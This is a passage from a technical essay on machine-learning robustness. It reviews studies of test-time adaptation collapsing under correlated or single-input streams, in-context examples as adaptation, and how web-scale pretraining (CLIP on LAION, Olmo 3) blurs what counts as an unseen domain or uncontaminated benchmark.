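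If shape had reversed instead of colour, the target inputs would have been identical and the method would have made the same update, but the update would have been correct. The error therefore comes from the method's assumption about confidence, which unlabelled inputs can't confirm.

*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), a benchmark of ten methods, concludes that no existing method handles all the common kinds of shift, even with favourable settings. It also finds that good settings are very hard to choose, because the effect of each update depends on earlier batches.

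### When the order of the inputs matters

Whether test examples are independent affects only how precisely a developer can measure a fixed model's error. But if a model learns from its inputs, their order can change the error itself. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) therefore describes a stream of inputs by two separate properties: how the distribution changes over time, and how strongly neighbouring inputs are correlated. These correspond to the "identically distributed" and "independent" parts of the i.i.d. assumption.

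Alhuwaider, Alfarra and colleagues (2025), in *ADVMEM*, tested the independence assumption with images cropped from videos. Their dataset has over 220,000 images of about 23,000 objects in 21 classes, so each object appears in roughly ten similar images. They corrupted the images severely and sent them to the model in batches of 64. The table gives average error rates. SHOT-IM uses the loss described above, and RoTTA learns from a small memory of past inputs that it keeps balanced across the predicted classes.

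| Order of the images | No adaptation | Tent | SHOT-IM | RoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image per object, shuffled | 62.4% | 46.8% | 39.3% | 53.4% |
| All images of an object in a row, objects shuffled | – | 94.0% | 94.7% | 51.3% |
| The same, with objects of one class close together | – | 94.0% | 95.1% | 79.3% |

Guessing at random among 21 classes gives an error of 95%, so Tent and SHOT-IM had lost almost all of the model's accuracy. A fixed model labels each image separately, so the order would not affect it. The likely cause is that a batch of 64 images now shows only about seven objects. If most of them are dogs, μ and σ describe dogs, and subtracting μ removes much of what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

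Alhuwaider and colleagues suspected that RoTTA performed poorly because its memory starts out empty, so they filled it with artificial images that the model confidently assigns to each class. Giving SHOT-IM such a memory cut its error to 48.9% when objects appeared in random order. When objects of one class appeared close together, RoTTA still had an error of 75.5%, well above the unadapted model's error on shuffled images. These results came from the best settings found in an extensive search, so a developer without target labels should expect worse results.

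Very small batches cause a different problem, even if the inputs are independent. The mean of 64 independent values is typically off by an eighth of a standard deviation, which is tolerable. With a single value, the mean is that value, so the normalised value x̄ is always zero. Image networks also average over positions in the picture, which reduces the problem. Sun and colleagues avoided it by normalising each input separately.

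Even with that change, minimising entropy can ruin a model's accuracy. In *The Batch Size Can Be One*, Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested such networks on corrupted ImageNet photographs that arrived one at a time. For fog, they ran every method 100 times with the images in a different random order, and counted a run as a collapse if accuracy fell below 5%. Tent collapsed in all 100 runs, and three methods published between 2024 and 2026 collapsed in 66%, 62% and 33% of them. All of these methods minimise entropy, and Hwang and colleagues explain that once a model is confidently wrong, each update reinforces the mistake. A developer who tested one of the three newer methods only once could therefore miss the problem.

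Changing label frequencies can do similar damage. Hwang and colleagues fed a model the same images in class order, showing every image of one class before any of the next. This lowered the average accuracy of EATA, a 2022 method that learns only from selected predictions, from 62% to 46% on one network. When the model also had to adapt to 15 kinds of corruption in sequence without a reset, accuracy was 60% with shuffled images and 9% in class order. That network doesn't use batch statistics, so the updates must have caused the loss. While the stream contains only one class, nothing stops the model from forgetting the others. The sequence of corruptions also breaks the assumption that there is a single target distribution to adapt to.

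*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) follows other work in using "wild" to describe conditions where label frequencies change, inputs arrive singly or several shifts are mixed. These conditions are ordinary for cameras and hospitals. In a hospital, patients arrive one at a time, and an outbreak can fill a ward with one disease.

Hwang and colleagues' method, OriTTA, never collapsed in the fog tests. Before release, it uses the network's final layer and artificial images to set an ideal location for the features of each class. In use, it moves an input's features towards the location for the predicted class, but only if they are already close. It also stores one input per predicted class and periodically reclassifies them all. If more than a quarter of the stored inputs get the same label, it restores the original model. On one network, with the 15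 corruptions in sequence and the images shuffled, OriTTA averaged 41% accuracy, against 27% for the best rival.

This makes adaptation much safer, but OriTTA assumes that a corruption shifts the features without moving the correct class boundaries. The colour-and-shape example has only two labels, so the check for collapse would need a threshold higher than a quarter. Even then it would not detect a problem, because the colour rule would still predict both labels equally often.

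True labels provide a better check. *Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning* (Baby, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies streams in which the correct answers arrive after each round of predictions, as when a later test confirms a diagnosis. Its method trains several copies of a model, each starting at a different time, and relies on those that have recently been most accurate. The method's guarantees hold even without information about when the distribution changes. But when the distribution changes abruptly, any method incurs extra error in that round, by an amount that depends on the size of the change. *WISE-ATTA* studies an approach that needs fewer labels, in which the model requests only a limited number during the stream.

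### Examples in a prompt

A language model can adapt without any change to its weights. A user puts a few solved examples in the prompt, and the model's answer to the next question depends on them. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* counts the prompt among five things that a test-time method can adjust. (Test-time training of language models also exists, and Sun and colleagues list a 2024 paper on it on their project page.)

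The user's prompt determines what target data the model receives. Solved cases from hospital B are labelled target data, and using them is supervised domain adaptation with very few labels. Unsolved cases from hospital B are unlabelled target inputs. If all the examples come from hospital A, the model gets no target data except the case it has to diagnose.

A few labelled examples can help a great deal. Suppose a model initially assigns 99% probability to colour matching the label 90% of the time, and 1% to colour matching only 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each labelled example in which colour doesn't match multiplies the odds of the second possibility by nine. Three such examples raise those odds from 1 to 99 to about 7 to 1. Tent, which adapts without labels, could process a million objects and move steadily in the wrong direction.

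This is how an ideal reasoner would use the examples, and a real language model need not behave that way.

The weaknesses of test-time adaptation have counterparts here. If the three examples all describe the same object, they provide only as much evidence as one example. The model's own earlier answers also stay in the prompt during a conversation, but they are not labels. If a model answered three questions by colour and then treated those answers as solved examples, they would shift the odds in favour of colour by a factor of 729. Starting a new conversation removes them, much as restoring the original network removes earlier updates in test-time training.

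### Adaptation or generalisation?

Researchers disagree about which methods these systems should be compared with. Xiao and colleagues count them as domain generalisation. A practical argument for this is that a developer with no target data has to ship either a fixed model or one that adapts itself, and comparing the two in the same target domain shows which is the better choice.

The other view is that researchers should compare methods that have the same data. By the end of a long stream, Tent has learned from thousands of target inputs, while a fixed model has learned from none. A higher score for Tent therefore doesn't show that it learned better from the source. Wang and colleagues accordingly compare Tent with domain adaptation methods. Sun and colleagues do the same for test-time training, but point out that the adaptation method had more target data than theirs did.

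The first comparison is useful for deciding what to deploy, but the second is fairer for judging methods, and it places these systems in different categories. Single-input test-time training belongs with domain generalisation, because it uses no target data beyond the input being labelled. The method of Xiao and colleagues, which computes a new classifier for each image without further training, belongs there too. Tent and online test-time training belong with unsupervised domain adaptation, and should ideally be compared with methods that have seen the same inputs at each moment. A language model with solved target cases in its prompt should be compared with a supervised method that has the same labels, including any that the developer used to choose the prompt. Every comparison should include the unadapted model and present the inputs in the order in which they would arrive in deployment,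 because shuffling them can hide a complete collapse.

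## Pretrained models and what counts as unseen

Domain generalisation requires a target domain that is absent from training, and pretrained models make this hard to guarantee. Suppose a developer trains a network on photographs, paintings and cartoons and tests it on sketches. If the network starts from random weights, sketches are new to it. But many developers now start from CLIP, which learned to match images with captions from 400 million pairs collected from the internet. A collection that large almost certainly contains sketches. Researchers often still describe this as domain generalisation, because they count only the images used for fine-tuning as training data.

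### Duplicates and familiar domains

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, distinguish two ways in which training data can overlap with a test. In sample contamination, the training data contain the test examples themselves or near copies of them. In domain contamination, they contain other examples from the test domain, such as sketches of different objects in a similar style. ("Domain" in this literature usually means a visual style.)

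Removing near-duplicates of test images from the training data does not remove domain contamination, the presence of other images from the test domain. An earlier study discarded images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, if they closely resembled images in six test sets. CLIP models trained on the rest still did well on sketches and other drawings, which looked like evidence of real generalisation. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the remaining 187 million images were sketches, paintings or graphics.

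Collecting new test data has the same limitation. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, compared 13 forecasting methods, six of them pretrained models, on data from 2026. All six models came out before then, so none could have memorised the answers. Yet they had their largest advantage on Wikipedia page views, which made up most of the training data for the TimesFM family. When the researchers ranked the six models on each series, the TimesFM models were on average 0.53 places ahead of a rival family on the Wikipedia data, but only 0.09 places ahead on everything else. Both families forecast the same series, so the difficulty of the series can't explain the difference. The effect is small, though, and TimesFM may be better at Wikipedia data for some other reason.

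In language models, there is no clear line between a duplicate and a familiar domain. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the open training data of the language model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", which are worded differently from a test question but teach how to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder set. Each published method for removing test questions from training data caught at most 6.5% of the duplicates.

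They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on artificial duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves but did not rise on a related test. Olmo 3 scored near chance on the related test, so the lack of improvement there is weak evidence. The gain on the half with no duplicates in the fine-tuning data is more informative.

### Training CLIP without renditions

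Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the effect of domain contamination by training CLIP without it. They started with about 200 million LAION images.

1. They labelled 19,000 random images by hand. "Natural" images are photographs or realistic renders that keep fine textures. "Renditions" are sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified textures. Images with elements of both, or of neither, are "ambiguous".
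2. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of these images, and set the thresholds so that 98% of the images accepted in a validation sample were correct.
3. They ran the classifiers on the whole collection, which gave 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They left out the remaining 64%.
4. They ran the same classifiers on 12 standard test sets, from ImageNet and its variants and from DomainNet, a collection of pictures in six styles. Many of these were mixed too. For example, about 10% of ImageNet-R, a popular test of renditions, appeared to be natural images. Keeping only the clear cases gave clean test sets.
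5. They trained CLIP models from scratch on several training sets of 57 million images.

| Training set | Accuracy on clean natural tests | Accuracy on clean rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 13 million natural training images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a point. On most rendition tests, a model trained without renditions reached only about 40% of the accuracy of a model trained on a random sample of the same size, and this ratio changed little as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images.

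Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization", and that domain generalisation remains unsolved even with very large datasets. The word "illusion" is fair if it refers to the belief that CLIP learned to recognise sketches from photographs. But the 40% accuracy is real, whatever its source. The 17.8% is also far above chance, which is below 1% on these tests, so the model did learn something about renditions from natural images. Models trained on more natural images also needed fewer renditions in their training data to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

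Sorting images by style may also change which objects they show, and the researchers did not control for this, so the model may have lacked examples of some objects as well as some styles. This probably doesn't explain the main result, because replacing natural images with renditions barely changed accuracy on photographs of much the same classes. The experiment also leaves out ambiguous images, which may be especially useful for connecting the two styles. Some renditions probably got through the filter, since only 95% of the images accepted as natural in a separate sample were actually natural, but that would make the true effect larger than the measured one. The study covers one pair of domains and one CLIP architecture, so applying its results to much larger models is an extrapolation.

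### New styles and new combinations

The LAION experiment removed all renditions at once, so it doesn't show what happens when only one style is missing. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on natural images plus selected parts of DomainNet, whose non-photographic styles are clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and rough doodles.

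They tested domain generalisation by leaving out a whole style. They also tested compositional generalisation, which means recognising a class in a style when the training data includes both, but never together. For example, the training data might contain photographs of cats and dogs but sketches only of cats, and the test would use sketches of dogs. Every accuracy in the table is for sketches of the same test classes.

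| Added to the natural images | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other classes | 19.2% |
| The four other styles | 30.1% |
| The four other styles, and sketches of other classes | 28.1% |
| The four other styles, and sketches of objects that are not possible answers | 36.9% |
| The four other styles, and sketches that include the test classes | 44.3% |

Variety helps with an unseen style. The four other styles closed 43% of the gap between the first and last rows.

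Partial exposure to sketches, however, slightly lowered accuracy. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model was learning a shortcut. If every training sketch shows a cat, for example, a model can learn that sketches are never dogs. They tested this by training on sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers, so that the shortcut could not favour a wrong answer, and accuracy rose to 36.9%.

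Doodles were harder. A model trained on all the styles recognised 51% of doodles from classes whose doodles were in its training data, but only 2% of doodles from other classes. Kempf and colleagues found that CLIP shared fewer internal features between doodles and other styles, which may be why what it learned from photographs and paintings did not transfer to doodles.

### Better methods or better pretraining?

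Most domain generalisation methods now fine-tune a pretrained model, so a higher benchmark score could come from a better method or a better pretrained model. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues investigated this on five DomainBed datasets in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024).

They first measured how closely each test image resembled its nearest neighbour in LAION, but this predicted accuracy only weakly. A much better predictor was the alignment score, which compares an image with its correct label before any fine-tuning:

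alignment = f(I) · g(T) / (‖f(I)‖ ‖g(T)‖).

Here f(I) is the list of numbers CLIP uses to represent the image, and g(T) is its list for a text such as "a photo of a dog". The score is higher when the two lists point in more similar directions. After fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from almost zero on images with the lowest scores to almost perfect on those with the highest. This supports what Teterwak and colleagues call the alignment hypothesis, that a fine-tuned model does well on a new domain if and only if pretraining had already aligned the images with their labels.

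They discarded images scoring below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and images scoring above 0.4, which often contained the object's name in writing. They split the rest at 0.21 into images that CLIP had learned well in pretraining and images it had learned poorly. The table gives average accuracy over the five datasets. MIRO keeps the network's features close to the pretrained ones, and CLIPood averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones.

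| Method | Learned well | Learned poorly |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| MIRO | 81.7% | 52.4% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuned on the target | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit pretraining and don't learn new features that generalise. I think the table supports a weaker claim, because CLIPood beat ERM by 10 points on the poorly learned images. It also improved on the original CLIP by 9.0 points on those images, compared with 5.7 points on the well-learned ones.

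A low score may also just mean that an image is difficult. The labelled object tended to be smaller in low-scoring images, and even a model trained on the target got a quarter of them wrong. Most of the remaining gap comes from one dataset of wildlife-camera photographs. On the poorly learned images in that dataset, CLIPood scored 20%, against 83% for a model trained on the target. The average gap on the other four datasets was less than 8 points.

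Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tested CLIP on a wider range of unfamiliar data. They fine-tuned it on ImageNet, tested it on 33 other datasets, and scored each dataset by how far its images and class names were from ImageNet's. The further away a dataset was, the less fine-tuning helped (a correlation of −0.76). On the most distant datasets, every method that retrained the whole network did worse than the original CLIP. However, the score only measures distance from ImageNet, and a dataset far from ImageNet may still be close to CLIP's pretraining data. The correlation also depends mostly on the class names. It was −0.61 with names alone and only −0.10 with images alone.

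Retraining CLIP without a particular domain takes a lot of compute, so Son and colleagues also tried to make the trained model forget one. They trained it until its features for DomainNet pictures were hard to tell from its features for random noise, while training it on ordinary captioned images to preserve its other abilities. Accuracy on DomainNet sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%, but average accuracy on the 33 datasets also fell, from 51.1% to 45.5%. Forgetting is therefore a rough substitute for never having seen the domain, because some of the knowledge remains and other abilities get worse.

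### Is broad data a legitimate answer?

Some researchers see broad data collection as a solution to distribution shift. If users will submit sketches, the developer can include sketches in the training data, which turns an unseen domain into a seen one. *Rethinking Domain Adaptation and Generalization in the Era of CLIP* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) treats CLIP's pretraining data as a combination of many source domains. Without any labelled DomainNet data, CLIP averaged 51.3% accuracy on five DomainNet styles. The better of two earlier adaptation methods, which used labelled photographs and unlabelled target images, averaged 50.2%. Naming the style in the prompt raised CLIP's average to 54.3%, and self-training on unlabelled target images raised it to 56.6%. The networks and pretraining data differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breadth. But for someone who needs to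 classify clip art, it matters little whether the model has seen clip art before.

The objection is that broad pretraining makes it hard to tell whether a model can generalise, and still leaves rare or future domains uncovered. The same CLIP model recognised only 13% of the doodles. A high average accuracy on familiar styles does not show that a model will work on images from a new scanner or a camera in a different forest. This matters most to people who, like Sculley and colleagues, want to know how models handle novel tasks.

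The colour-and-shape example illustrates both positions. Suppose the developer adds labelled target objects to the source data until they make up more than 18.75% of the total. Colour then matches the label less than 75% of the time across the combined data, so ERM switches to the shape rule and target accuracy rises from 10% to 75%. But in a further domain where shape is reversed, the new model would score 25%.

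If target objects made up just 10% of the data, ERM would keep the colour rule, so having seen the target would not help the model. Renditions made up only an estimated 8% to 14% of the random LAION sample, yet they helped a great deal. This is probably because a network can recognise a sketch as a sketch and learn to treat it differently, but it cannot tell which domain a single round, red object came from.

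There is also evidence that strong models can handle some truly unfamiliar inputs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that blur and noise, long used to test robustness, are common in web images, so they designed six artificial distortions that should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds a picture from tiles of other pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. They compared 58 vision models with 19 people in a laboratory. The best models roughly matched the best person on three distortions and were far ahead on the other three, although people beat every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines. A few years earlier, people had been well ahead on tests of this kind.

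Training on the distortions still made a large difference. One CLIP-based model's average over the six distortions rose from 57% to 88% after Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on them. The distortions also leave the correct label unchanged, so the results don't show what happens when a spurious feature's correlation with the label reverses.

If developers can list the domains where a model will be used, collecting data from those domains seems to be the best strategy, because in these studies training on the target or on similar data usually gave the highest accuracy. For domains they didn't foresee, they have to rely on generalisation.

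### Models with undisclosed training data

The developers of most leading models don't publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't establish that a domain is unseen. Spiesberger and colleagues could count duplicates only because Olmo 3's data are open. They found that one of the training sets contained almost half of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle test on which Olmo's developers had reported results. The developers have since corrected this.

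Researchers have to rely on indirect signs of what a closed model was trained on. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) presents a score for detecting whether a model was trained on a given dataset. Among datasets that the models had not seen, those more closely related to the training data scored highest. The score may therefore reflect familiar domains as well as familiar examples, but a low score would not prove that a domain was absent from the training data.

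A frontier model's high score on public sketches is thus weak evidence that it would do well in a domain unlike anything in its training data, but we can't conclude that it would do badly either. The CLIP models in the LAION experiments are tiny by current standards, so we can't use the 17.8% figure to estimate how well a frontier model would recognise sketches after training only on photographs, and outsiders can't run that experiment. Newly invented tests such as LAION-C are a better guide, at least until similar images appear in training data.

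Outsiders can still measure a model's error on a particular target. If hospital B labels a fresh random sample of its own scans, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the model's error there, whether or not the pretraining data included similar scans.
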